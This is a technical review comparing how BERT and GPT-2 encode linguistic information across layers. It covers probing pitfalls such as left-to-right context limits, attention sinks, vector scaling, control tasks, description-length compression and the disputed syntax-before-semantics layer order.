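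The lower-case spelling makes this example unnecessarily hard. GPT-2 would normally receive "China Today", where the second capital shows that the phrase is a name. To compare the two models fairly, an experimenter could use the version of BERT that keeps capitals. Lower-casing GPT-2's input would also make the inputs match, but GPT-2 was trained on text with ordinary capitalization and might do worse for that reason alone.

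The damage varies by task. In each pair below, GPT-2 produces the same states for the bold words in both sentences, but the correct labels differ.

| Task | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | I know **her**. (object pronoun) | I know **her** brother. (possessive) |
| Entity type | **Washington** was born in 1732. (person) | **Washington** was hot in July. (place) |
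| Semantic role | The **branch** **broke**. (thing that breaks) | The **branch** **broke** the window. (what breaks it) |
| Coreference | The **trophy** didn't fit in the suitcase because **it** was too big. (yes) | The **trophy** didn't fit in the suitcase because **it** was too small. (no) |

In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2, a probe for a task with one marked word, such as part-of-speech tagging, has no access to the words after that word. When a task marks two spans, only the words after both are missing, so dependency labeling is affected fairly little in many sentences. Constituent labeling is affected even less, because the state of a phrase's last token can reflect the whole phrase.

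*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), which describes software for measuring how much a word's hidden states differ between contexts, warns about the same problem. A lower score for a left-to-right model doesn't show weaker sensitivity to context unless the experimenter has accounted for the word's position in the sentence.

Missing words can also distort the layer at which a model appears to perform a task. In BERT, difficult cases raise a task's average layer. If GPT-2 can never resolve some of these cases, its average will depend more on easy ones and will be lower. GPT-2 would then appear to process entities earlier than BERT only because it failed on the difficult cases.

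### Giving both models the same words

One remedy is to probe the state of a later token, such as "interview" or the last token of the sentence. This leaves the model and its input unchanged, but it tests something different. The probe now tests whether GPT-2 stores the label for "today" in the state of another word, which may serve no purpose for the model. If a sentence has three names, the probe also needs some indication of which one to label. Failure at a later token is therefore weak evidence that GPT-2 never computed the label.

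Another option is to give GPT-2 the sentence twice and read the states from the second copy. The second "today" can draw on the whole first copy, including "cnn interview". A state still can't use anything from a layer above it, so layer numbers keep their meaning. But once GPT-2 has the start of the second copy, it can predict the rest by copying, which may change what the states contain, particularly in the top layers. It would make sense to repeat BERT's input as well and check whether its profile stays the same.

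There is some evidence that repetition gives left-to-right models usable information. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) looks at multiple-choice questions whose answer options come before the passage, so the options' hidden states can't reflect it. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2% on average. This experiment measured answer accuracy rather than probe performance, but it suggests that the second copy's states contain something useful that the first copy's states lack.

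The most drastic remedy is to remove the attention mask. Switching it off in GPT-2 would produce states unlike any that its later layers learned to process, so the model needs further training, as in Weller and colleagues' conversions. That training changes the weights, so the probe describes a modified version of GPT-2.

It takes less compute to leave GPT-2 unchanged and remove the later words from BERT's input. The experimenter cuts off each sentence after the last marked word and probes both models on what remains. The unfinished sentences may hurt BERT's score somewhat, but neither model needs retraining. If BERT's score falls to GPT-2's level, BERT's access to later words probably explains the original gap. For the claims about order and place, one could also keep only the examples whose labels people can determine from the words up to that point.

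### Why GPT-2's first token stands apart

Van Aken and colleagues left the first token out of their GPT-2 plots. Its vector was clearly separated from those of the other tokens at every layer except the word vectors, the first layer and the last. Later work explains this separation, which also affects probes.

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few numbers in a model's hidden states are vastly larger than the rest. They call a number a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta, the largest was about 2,000 and the median about 0.2. Massive activations occur at fixed coordinates and barely change with the input. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token. They generally appear in the early layers and disappear in the last, so they are present in roughly the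 same layers where van Aken and colleagues saw the separation.

The same token attracts a great deal of attention, a pattern called an attention sink. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied it in GPT-2 small with 300 texts of 40 tokens each. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. The sink arises roughly like this:

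1. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for the position to each token's vector.
2. The feed-forward network in the first layer turns the vector for position 1 into one with enormous values at three of the 768 coordinates.
3. The formula for attention weights in later layers contains a term that is the same for every attending token, and this term responds strongly to those three coordinates.
4. Later tokens therefore give the first position a high weight, whatever the text is about.

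Ran-Milo and colleagues checked this by changing one part at a time. Setting the first token's word vector to zero left the sink at 99.7% of its original strength, but giving that token the second token's position vector left only 3%. The effect therefore depends on the token's position rather than the word. Disconnecting the three coordinates from the attention formula reduced the sink to 65%, so something else also contributes.

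*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) points out that the first token is a convenient attention sink because it can attend only to itself, so its state never contains any context. Attention weights must add up to one, even when there is nothing useful to attend to. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that the first token's state has a very large norm but passes on only a small vector, so attending to it adds little. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an argument by Barbero and colleagues (2025) that the sink also keeps the states of different tokens from blending too much over many layers.

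The first token's hidden state holds little usable information about its word. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that, after the layer where the massive activations appear, this state points in almost the same direction for every input. Normalisation makes this worse. Before a GPT-2 layer uses a state, it subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If one number is 3,000 and the others lie between −1 and 1, the standard deviation is about 108. The large number then becomes roughly 28 and all the others land within about 0.02 of each other, which almost removes the differences that might have identified the word.

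A probe that gets a sentence's first word from GPT-2 is therefore at a serious disadvantage. A good solution is to put an extra token, such as GPT-2's document boundary marker, in front of every sentence, where BERT already has a marker. Since the sink follows the position, the extra token should take it over, and the first real word becomes an ordinary second token. This is better than discarding first words, which would remove far more examples of some labels than others because many sentences begin with their subject.

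The experimenter should then exclude the extra token from the stored states but leave it unchanged inside the model. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, the model's average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their mean values made no difference.

### Vector lengths and crowded directions

Even without the first token, GPT-2's states can differ a lot in scale from one layer to the next, because each layer adds its output to the states it receives. When training a probe, a step size that suits vectors of length 10 may be far too large or too small for vectors of length 300. A layer can therefore get a low score because its probe was poorly trained.

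The usual remedy is to standardise the states. For each layer, the experimenter subtracts the mean of each coordinate and divides by its standard deviation, both computed on the training sentences. A linear probe could in principle undo this, so standardising removes no information and only makes the probe easier to train. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), which reports a value of 17,536 at the first token of one model, trains its probes on both raw and standardised states. This is a good habit, because a profile that changes between the two versions reflects the probe's training more than the model.

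Other studies scale every state to length one, as *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) does before comparing models by relative depth. This discards the states' length, but probably loses little information. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), a probe for part of speech averaged 79.9% when it had only the direction of the states and 26.1% when it had only their length, where guessing would give about 17%. Scaling doesn't help with massive activations, because the few huge numbers still account for almost all of the length.

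Many comparisons of hidden states use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If all states share a large common component, any two of them will have a high cosine similarity. Suppose each state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The cosine similarity between the states of two unrelated words is then 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, even though it is 0 between their individual vectors.

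*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) summarises research on how hidden states vary across layers. Ethayarajh (2019) showed that a word's states in different sentences become less similar towards the top of a model, so they depend more on context. Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) found that crowding peaks in the middle layers of left-to-right models but varies less with depth in bidirectional ones. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of "bank" could therefore indicate a close resemblance at one layer and be almost uninformative at another.

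To correct for this crowding, the experimenter can subtract each layer's mean state before calculating cosines, and report how far the similarity exceeds that of randomly chosen words at the same layer. The experimenter has to remove the first token before calculating the mean, because its huge values would distort it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues (2025) trace part of the compression in the middle layers to such massive activations. Crowding matters less for linear probes, which can learn to ignore a component that all states share.

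### Words split into several tokens

If a tokeniser splits "pineapples" into "pinea" and "pples", the experimenter has to choose which state represents the word. In BERT, either state works from layer 1 upwards, because each can contain information from both pieces. In GPT-2, the state for "pinea" can't contain information about the ending, so a probe that uses only the first piece couldn't distinguish the plural from the singular. Using the last piece in both models avoids this problem. Edge probing's learned weights also solve it, because they let the probe give more weight to the more informative piece.

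At layer 0, the last piece's vector represents only "pples", because the model has not yet combined the word's pieces. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) traces part of this process to a few attention heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) in layer 1, which pass information from the first piece of a word to a later one. If the layer 0 baseline uses only the last piece, part of the improvement over it will come from reassembling the word rather than from sentence context. A baseline that averages the vectors of all the pieces is fairer.

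A rare name might also be one token in GPT-2 and three in BERT, and BERT would then need its first layers to combine the pieces, while GPT-2 would not. The simplest check is to repeat the analysis on only the words that both tokenisers leave whole. These are mostly common words, so they represent names and technical terms poorly. But if the two models' profiles differ on the full set of words and agree on this subset, the tokenisers are the likely reason for the difference.

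## Measuring at which layer a property can be read

Once the hidden states are comparable, the experimenter still has to turn probe scores into a layer number. Several methods do this, and they can give different layers for the same model. Some also work less well on GPT-2 than on BERT.

### Mixing weights and cumulative scores

Tenney and colleagues built both of their measures on a probe that receives a blend of layers. For each token, the probe's input is

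h = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L)

Here h₀ to h_L are the token's hidden states at layers 0 to L. The mixing weights s₀ to s_L are positive and add up to one, and γ scales the whole blend. Training adjusts these numbers together with the rest of the probe. The centre of gravity is then the average layer, with each layer counted according to its weight:

centre of gravity = 0 × s₀ + 1 × s₁ + … + L × s_L

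For the cumulative scores, the probe for layer ℓ blends only layers 0 to ℓ, and the gain from that layer is the improvement over the probe before it:

Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ−1

expected layer = (1 × Δ₁ + 2 × Δ₂ + … + L × Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

The sum starts at layer 1, so it leaves out examples that a probe can label without context. It also leaves out examples that no probe labels correctly. For the rest, the result is roughly the layer at which the probe first labels an example correctly.

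Suppose a four-layer model has cumulative F1 scores of 80, 90, 93, 94 and 94 at layers 0 to 4. The gains are 10, 3, 1 and 0, so the expected layer is 19/14, or about 1.4. A probe with access to all the layers might rely mostly on layer 3, because even the difficult examples are readable there. If its weights on layers 0 to 4 were 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, the centre of gravity would be 2.85. The two numbers differ because the expected layer shows where most examples become readable, while the centre of gravity shows which layers the probe relies on most.

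BERT-large showed the same gap between early gains and late mixing weights. Tenney and colleagues noticed that highly concentrated weights peaked at or just after the highest layers that still improved the score.

The expected layer has another weakness, because gains can be negative. Adding a layer sometimes lowers the probe's score, as happened in the last one or two layers of BERT-large. If layer 4 in the example lowered the score from 94 to 92, the expected layer would drop from 1.4 to 0.9, which is below the first layer included in the measure.

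### Vectors of unequal length

Mixing weights have a more serious problem when a model's vectors are much longer at some layers than at others. Suppose the vectors have length 1 at layer 0 and length 30 at layer 1. With equal weights, layer 0 would hardly affect the blend. For both layers to contribute equally, the probe would need weights of about 0.97 and 0.03. The centre of gravity would then be 0.03, as if the probe used almost only layer 0.

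Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, measured the lengths of 500 tokens' vectors at every layer of BERT and XLNet, a Transformer released after BERT, and averaged over three runs. BERT's vectors had similar lengths throughout, but XLNet's were far shorter at layer 0 than at any other layer. Toshniwal and colleagues had earlier concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on layer 0 for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weight may only have compensated for the short vectors.

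GPT-2 probably has the same problem, since its states can also grow from layer to layer. Scaling the states before blending them would help, and Fayyaz and colleagues did this in an additional analysis. But neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so a probe can shift weight between them with little effect on its score. Probing each layer separately is safer, and Fayyaz and colleagues did this for their main results.

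### Control tasks and selectivity

Even when each layer is probed separately, accuracy can depend more on the probe than on the layer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if a hidden state preserves all the information in the input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

They proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part of speech, the experimenter assigns every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Dog" might always be a preposition and "runs" always an adjective. The language model can't have learned these tags from its training text, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two results:

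selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows three probes on ELMo's first layer.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer with 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer with 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe beat the linear one by only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at memorising random tags. For dependencies, the control task attaches each word either to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. A 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on this arbitrary rule (93.0) than on real grammar (92.3). Making the hidden layer smaller reliably improved selectivity, but dropout, a popular way to restrain large probes by randomly switching off parts of the network during training, did not.

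Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe for part of speech had an accuracy of 97.2 on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be higher on the first layer because probes can identify the word more easily there.

Selectivity is a poor way to locate a property in GPT-2. In Voita and colleagues' next-token model, information about the current word faded towards the top. If GPT-2 does the same, the control task will become harder in its upper layers, and selectivity will rise there even if part of speech is no easier to read. Selectivity is better suited to choosing a probe and then checking, layer by layer, that it isn't just memorising words.

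Other researchers object to how control tasks work. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in a control task. The ideal way to solve the control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes it quite unlike the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on the control task must come from the probe alone. Its method, which trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.5% on random tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but another of the paper's tests suggested the opposite.

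Control tasks are still standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the way to check a high probing score. Experimenters can also adapt them to test for a shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels to positions instead of words, because its probes could have relied on a state's position. A similar control would be useful for GPT-2 if some labels are more common near the start of a sentence.

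### Description length and compression

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with description length, which also reflects how hard it is to reach that accuracy. Description length is the number of bits needed to send every label for a set of words to someone who already has the words' hidden states.

If the probe learns nothing from the states, sending each label takes log₂K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. For the 18 entity types, this is about 4.17 bits, so 1,000 labels take about 4,170 bits. A good probe needs fewer bits. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 bits for 0.99. When the probe is confidently wrong and gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01, sending that label takes about 6.6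 bits.

Bob also needs the probe to decode the message. The online code lets him train it himself:

1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the examples at the full price.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on these examples, with the same random starting values.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to encode the next batch, which brings the total to 0.2%.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with batches of roughly doubling size until Bob has all the labels.

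The total number of bits is the description length. If a property is easy to read, the probe makes good predictions after a few batches, and the later batches take few bits. If the probe has to memorise thousands of words first, the total is much higher, even if its final accuracy is the same.

Fayyaz and colleagues report the result as compression:

compression = N × log₂K / description length

N is the number of labels. If the 1,000 entity labels take 278 bits, compression is 4,170/278 = 15. A value of 1 means the probe saved no bits.

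Voita and Titov also tested a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's parameters and uses fewer bits for a simple probe than for a complicated one. It gave similar results to the online code, which is easier to use because it works with an ordinary probe.

Voita and Titov compared description length with accuracy on ELMo's layers, using a large probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to be unselective. At layer 0, the probe's accuracy was 93.7% on part of speech and 96.3% on the random control tags, which would suggest that the random tags were easier to predict. But the online code took 173,000 bits for the real tags and 302,000 for the random ones. At layer 1, the accuracies were 97.5% and 91.9%, while the random tags took more than five times as many bits as the real ones. Description length also stayed stable across ten versions of the probe, so it depends less than accuracy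 does on the experimenter's choices.

Compression is inflated when some labels are much more common than others. Suppose 90% of the word pairs in a coreference dataset don't refer to the same thing. A code based only on this percentage needs about 0.47 bits per label instead of 1, which gives a compression of 2.1 without using the hidden states. Compression should therefore be compared with its value at layer 0, and a compression of 4 on one task can't be compared with 15 on another.

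### Compression in BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz and colleagues used the online code on the base versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, which all have 12 layers. ELECTRA is trained to detect which words in a text a second network has replaced. The table gives the highest compression for each task, with the layer in brackets.

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 15.25 (8) | 14.13 (6) | 16.15 (8) |
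| Entity types | 16.87 (9) | 15.46 (4) | 16.88 (6) |
| Semantic roles | 13.94 (7) | 13.32 (4) | 14.44 (7) |
| Coreference | 4.58 (9) | 3.97 (9) | 5.88 (10) |
| Relation classification | 3.04 (9) | 2.97 (10) | 3.37 (8) |

ELECTRA had the highest compression on every task, though its lead over BERT on entity types was negligible. XLNet had the lowest throughout, which is a little surprising, since it usually does better than BERT after fine-tuning. In all three models, compression started low, rose towards the middle layers and fell again before the top.

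Fayyaz and colleagues found that linguistic information lies in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. They suggest that the training objectives cause this difference. BERT and XLNet are trained to predict words from their last layer, so their last layers may lose information about grammar and meaning. ELECTRA is trained to detect replaced words, which depends on how well each word fits its context, so this information remains useful through its last layer. The explanation is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it because the three models differ in more than their objectives.

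XLNet's early peaks aren't evidence about left-to-right models such as GPT-2. Like GPT-2, XLNet predicts words one at a time, but it does so in shuffled orders and therefore learns to use context on both sides. In "the car stopped", it may have to predict "car" from both "the" and "stopped", whereas GPT-2 only ever predicts "car" from "the".

Fayyaz and colleagues then fine-tuned all three models on MNLI, a dataset in which the model has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The information usually shifted towards earlier layers, mainly because the top layers lost some of it. The loss was greatest in XLNet, where compression for entity types at layer 12 fell from 10.84 to 5.38, compared with 15.64 to 13.60 in BERT and 14.10 to 11.21 in ELECTRA. But XLNet's best compression for entity types rose slightly, from 15.46 to 15.91, so the information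 was still easy to read at lower layers.

They checked these changes without probes by comparing how similar the models' states for 5,000 sentences were to one another before and after fine-tuning. XLNet's states changed drastically, while BERT's and ELECTRA's changed mostly in the top layers. Classifiers trained on each layer for the MNLI task gave consistent results. Before fine-tuning, the most useful layers were low in XLNet, in the middle in BERT and high in ELECTRA. Fine-tuning greatly improved results in the upper half of XLNet's layers, which had held less linguistic information before.

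### Best layer or centre of gravity

The best layer in a profile like these is easy to understand but can depend on tiny differences. XLNet's compression for coreference stays between 3.88 and 3.97 from layer 4 to layer 9. Layer 9 has the best score, but another random seed could easily make another of these layers the best.

A centre of gravity uses the scores from every layer and is more stable than the peak layer. Fayyaz and colleagues calculated it as the average layer number, weighted by each layer's compression instead of by mixing weights. But a centre of gravity can hide real differences between models. For example, if one model scores 2, 4, 6, 4 and 2 at layers 0 to 4 and another scores 2, 6, 5, 3 and 2, the first peaks at layer 2 and the second at layer 1. Their centres are 36/18 = 2.0 and 33/18 ≈ 1.83, only a sixth of a layer apart.

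The centres are so close because every layer's score counts, even when it is no higher than layer 0's. Subtracting the layer 0 score from each layer leaves 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 for the first model and 0, 4, 3, 1 and 0 for the second. The centres are then 2.0 and 1.63, which better reflects the difference between the models.

The same thing happens with real models. The table shows both calculations for the layer-by-layer compressions that Fayyaz and colleagues published. The first number in each cell is the ordinary centre, and the second is the centre after subtracting layer 0.

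| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 6.5 / 7.0 | 6.1 / 6.2 | 6.7 / 7.4 |
| Entity types | 6.5 / 7.3 | 6.0 / 6.1 | 6.4 / 6.9 |
| Semantic roles | 6.3 / 7.0 | 6.0 / 5.9 | 6.4 / 7.0 |
| Coreference | 6.5 / 7.9 | 6.1 / 6.5 | 6.8 / 8.3 |
| Relation classification | 6.6 / 7.6 | 6.4 / 7.2 | 6.7 / 7.7 |

A model with the same compression at every layer would have an ordinary centre of 6.0, and all 15 values are less than one layer from that. XLNet is earlier than BERT on every task by both calculations. The claim about ELECTRA has weaker support, because ELECTRA is clearly later than BERT on coreference and somewhat later on dependencies, but about the same on semantic roles and relations, and earlier on entity types.

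In BERT's column, coreference comes well after dependencies once layer 0 is subtracted, as in Tenney and colleagues' results. But semantic roles, which come after dependencies in the published order, tie with them at 7.0 and peak earlier. If GPT-2 showed the same tie, it would match BERT but depart from the published order.

### How secure the order is in BERT

Four other studies challenge the order more directly. Some tasks involve longer stretches of text than others, which can affect where they appear in the order. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, measured the distance from the first marked token to the last in seven edge-probing tasks on BERT-base. As they included examples with longer distances, the expected layer rose for dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations. A task can therefore seem to come late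 because its dataset contains many distant word pairs.

The mix of lengths in a dataset can reverse the order of two tasks. Suppose short dependencies have an expected layer of 3 and long ones 5, while short entities are at 4 and long ones at 6. Dependencies come first at either length. But if the dataset contains only long dependencies and short entities, dependencies average 5 and entities 4, so entities seem to come first. In BERT, Slobodkin and colleagues found that entity types had a later expected layer than dependencies in every range of lengths, but the order reversed when they compared entities of length 3 to 5 with dependencies of length 9 or more.

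By choosing different lengths for each task, they could produce 196 rankings of the seven tasks. Seven tasks have 5,040 possible rankings, so length can't fully explain the order. They recommend plotting the expected layer separately for each range of lengths, or giving the tasks the same mix of lengths before comparing them. Experimenters who restrict a GPT-2 comparison to examples with enough context on the left should recheck the mix of lengths, because the restriction will probably change it.

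The choice of labels matters too, particularly for semantic roles. In *A Matter of Framing*, Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020) probed multilingual BERT with three labelling schemes on the same sentences. PropBank uses a few numbered roles and stays close to syntax. VerbNet groups verbs into classes and has about 30 general roles, such as agent and instrument. FrameNet's roles are specific to a type of situation, such as the buyer and seller in a purchase. The English data had 5 PropBank labels, 23 VerbNet labels and 189 FrameNet labels.

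The probe for each scheme learned separate mixing weights for the verb and for the participant. For the participant, all three probes relied mostly on the layers also useful for dependencies. For the verb, the PropBank probe again relied on these layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers useful for identifying the word itself. This makes sense because a FrameNet role depends on which kind of event the verb describes.

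The German PropBank labels were converted from FrameNet-style annotation, and their mixing weights for verbs resembled those for VerbNet and FrameNet. So semantic roles can appear at different depths even in two datasets with the same name. These results rest on mixing weights, which are less misleading for BERT than for XLNet, but they would still need checking with one probe per layer.

A third objection is that the layer where a property is easiest to read may not be where it first becomes readable. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, therefore measured what each layer adds to the one before it:

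gain at layer ℓ = accuracy with layers ℓ and ℓ−1 together − accuracy with layer ℓ−1 alone

The probe takes both layers as input so that information lost in the newer layer doesn't mask the information that layer adds. Kunz and Kuhlmann then divided each layer's positive gain by the sum of all positive gains to get that layer's share.

They chose two pairs of tasks with an expected order. In one pair, the probe labelled the parts of speech of words used in their most common way and words used in a less common way, such as "run" as a noun if it's usually a verb. In the other, it located a word's syntactic parent (the word it depends on) and its grandparent (the parent's parent). Unusual parts of speech and grandparents should be readable at later layers because they seem to need more context.

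In English BERT, accuracy was highest at layers 4 to 7 on all four tasks, but layers 1 to 3 accounted for 83% of the total gain for common parts of speech, 75% for unusual ones, 79% for parents and 57% for grandparents. Gains came later for grandparents than for parents on average across seven BERT models for different languages. But contrary to the expected order, unusual parts of speech made 35% of their total gain in layer 1, compared with 24% for common ones.

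The results also varied between the seven models. Accuracy on common parts of speech peaked at layer 2 in Turkish BERT and at layer 6 in German BERT. These models differ in training text as well as language, so the cause is unclear. In *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) found that the information for part-of-speech tagging alone was spread over different parts of the network in Dutch and multilingual BERT.

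Measuring gains also has drawbacks. Kunz and Kuhlmann note that a Transformer can carry information past a layer unchanged, and that their measure doesn't count losses. A large gain in layer 1 is also unsurprising, because this is the first layer with context. The gain may come from easy examples, as Tenney and colleagues suggested for their early gains.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) asked in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* whether the original evidence showed a pipeline. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, all the syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. Niu and colleagues compared the order of the tasks' best layers with the expected order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. τ was 0.60 for all ten tasks but only 0.27 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. Surface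 information seems to come first, but the evidence that syntax comes before semantics is weak.

Whether Tenney and colleagues' eight tasks follow the expected order across layers depends on the measure. That order correlated strongly with the tasks' expected layers (r = 0.93) but weakly with their centres of gravity (r = 0.32, not statistically significant). The weak correlation may not be a fair test, because it includes tasks such as relation classification that have no clear place in the original order.

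Niu and colleagues don't accept the strong correlation as proof either. They argue that layer numbers only rank the layers, so it makes no sense to average them as if they were evenly spaced. The gains on the three most semantic tasks are also spread throughout the model, so their average layer indicates little about where each task belongs. They conclude that the data fit a pipeline no better than they fit the alternative that every layer contains surface, syntactic and semantic information.

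Their own probe, trained with 20 random seeds, learned which tokens and layers to use for each sentence. Agreement with the expected order was again moderate across all tasks (τ = 0.50) and very weak without the surface tasks (0.13). The preferred layer varied between sentences, with a standard deviation of more than one layer on six of the ten tasks. The preferred tokens were much more consistent. On the tense task, for example, the probe focused on the verb or the part of it that carries the ending.

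Despite these challenges, coreference still comes later than dependencies in BERT when the experimenter measures with compression. But the order of closely related tasks, such as dependencies and semantic roles, is too uncertain to use as a standard for GPT-2.

### A measure for comparing BERT and GPT-2

The best main measure is probably compression, calculated for each layer separately and compared with layer 0. The procedure would be:

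1. Standardise the states at each layer and choose a small probe that does well on the real task but poorly on a control task.
2. Calculate the online description length for both models from the same sentences and marked spans, with several random seeds and several orders of the training examples.
3. Convert it to compression and subtract the value at layer 0.
4. Plot the full profile, then report the best layer and the centre of gravity of the gains, each divided by the number of layers.
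5. Repeat the comparison for separate ranges of span length, and use more than one labelling scheme for semantic roles.

The experimenter has to run the same procedure on BERT. For the claim about order, they should count how often one task comes before another across the repeated runs. For the claim about place, the difference between BERT and GPT-2 should be clearly larger than the variation between runs of the same model.

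The procedure still misses properties that a probe can read only by combining several layers. Giving the probe two neighbouring layers at once, as Kunz and Kuhlmann did, would partly test for this. Because the procedure measures where a property is easiest to read, finding where it first appears also requires measuring how much the probe improves from each layer to the next.

The centre of gravity is also somewhat arbitrary. It treats all steps between layers as equal, and it depends on the scale. An increase in compression from 2 to 3 saves many more bits than one from 15 to 16, but both count as 1. Switching from compression to bits can therefore move the centre, though it doesn't change the best layer. And if GPT-2's later layers barely improve on layer 0, perhaps because the decisive words come later in the sentence, the centre will mostly reflect noise, and it's better not to report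 a layer at all.

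## Results for word forms and syntax

Researchers have tested BERT's syntax far more often than GPT-2's. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of Transformer language models, with a cut-off in July 2025. Of these, 59% studied only bidirectional models and 28% only left-to-right ones. About 44 articles (13%) compared the two. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the individual results in the review's database.

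The review broadly supports the claim that the models contain syntactic information. Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering it. The real success rate may be lower because, as Graichen and colleagues note, researchers publish positive findings more often than negative ones.

Among the 56 studies that reported where probing worked best, the middle layers were the most common result, but this is weaker evidence about GPT-2 than it looks. If these studies have the same mix of models as the whole review, most of them describe BERT and its relatives, so the middle layers could be the most common result even if GPT-2 were quite different. Studies also differ in where they divide "middle" from "upper" layers. The evidence on GPT-2 therefore has to come from the few studies that measured it, ideally alongside BERT.

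### Inflection and word identity in 25 models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran the same probes on 25 models. They range from BERT-base and GPT-2 small to left-to-right models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and the newest came out in 2024. The probes had two tasks:

- For inflection, the probe predicts a word's grammatical form. English has eight options here, including plural noun, past-tense verb and superlative adjective.
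- For word identity, the probe predicts which dictionary word the form belongs to. "Walk", "walks" and "walked" all count as "walk".

The English data contained about 55,000 nouns, verbs and adjectives, covering 7,848 dictionary words. When the tokeniser split a word, Li and Subramani used the state of its last piece. On every layer, they trained a linear probe and a small network with 64 hidden units. The table shows the linear probes' percentage accuracy at five relative depths. DeBERTa is a later bidirectional model with 24 layers.

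| Task | Model | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | BERT-base | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| Inflection | GPT-2 small | 93.9 | 94.8 | 97.1 | 95.6 | 90.9 |
| Inflection | Llama 3.1 8B | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |
| Word identity | BERT-base | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| Word identity | GPT-2 small | 84.0 | 73.7 | 67.1 | 61.8 | 53.0 |
| Word identity | DeBERTa-v3-large | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
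| Word identity | Llama 3.1 8B | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |

BERT-base and GPT-2 small give very similar results for inflection. Probes on both models score best halfway up the layers, so the presence claim and the place claim both hold at this coarse resolution. The shared result is fairly modest, though, because the layer 0 vectors already give an accuracy of 93% to 94%. The spelling of a word like "walked" or "houses" is enough to reveal its form. By the middle layer, context has removed about 65% of the remaining errors in BERT and 52% in GPT-2.

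Linear probes recover word identity less well from the last layer than from the first in every model that Li and Subramani tested on English. They report that the decline is fastest in bidirectional models, but this is mostly due to DeBERTa, which loses 60 points. BERT-base loses 35 and GPT-2 small loses 31, a gap too small to suggest a difference between the two types of model. Llama loses only 12, but its states contain 4,096 numbers instead of 768, which makes it much easier for a linear probe to tell thousands of words apart.

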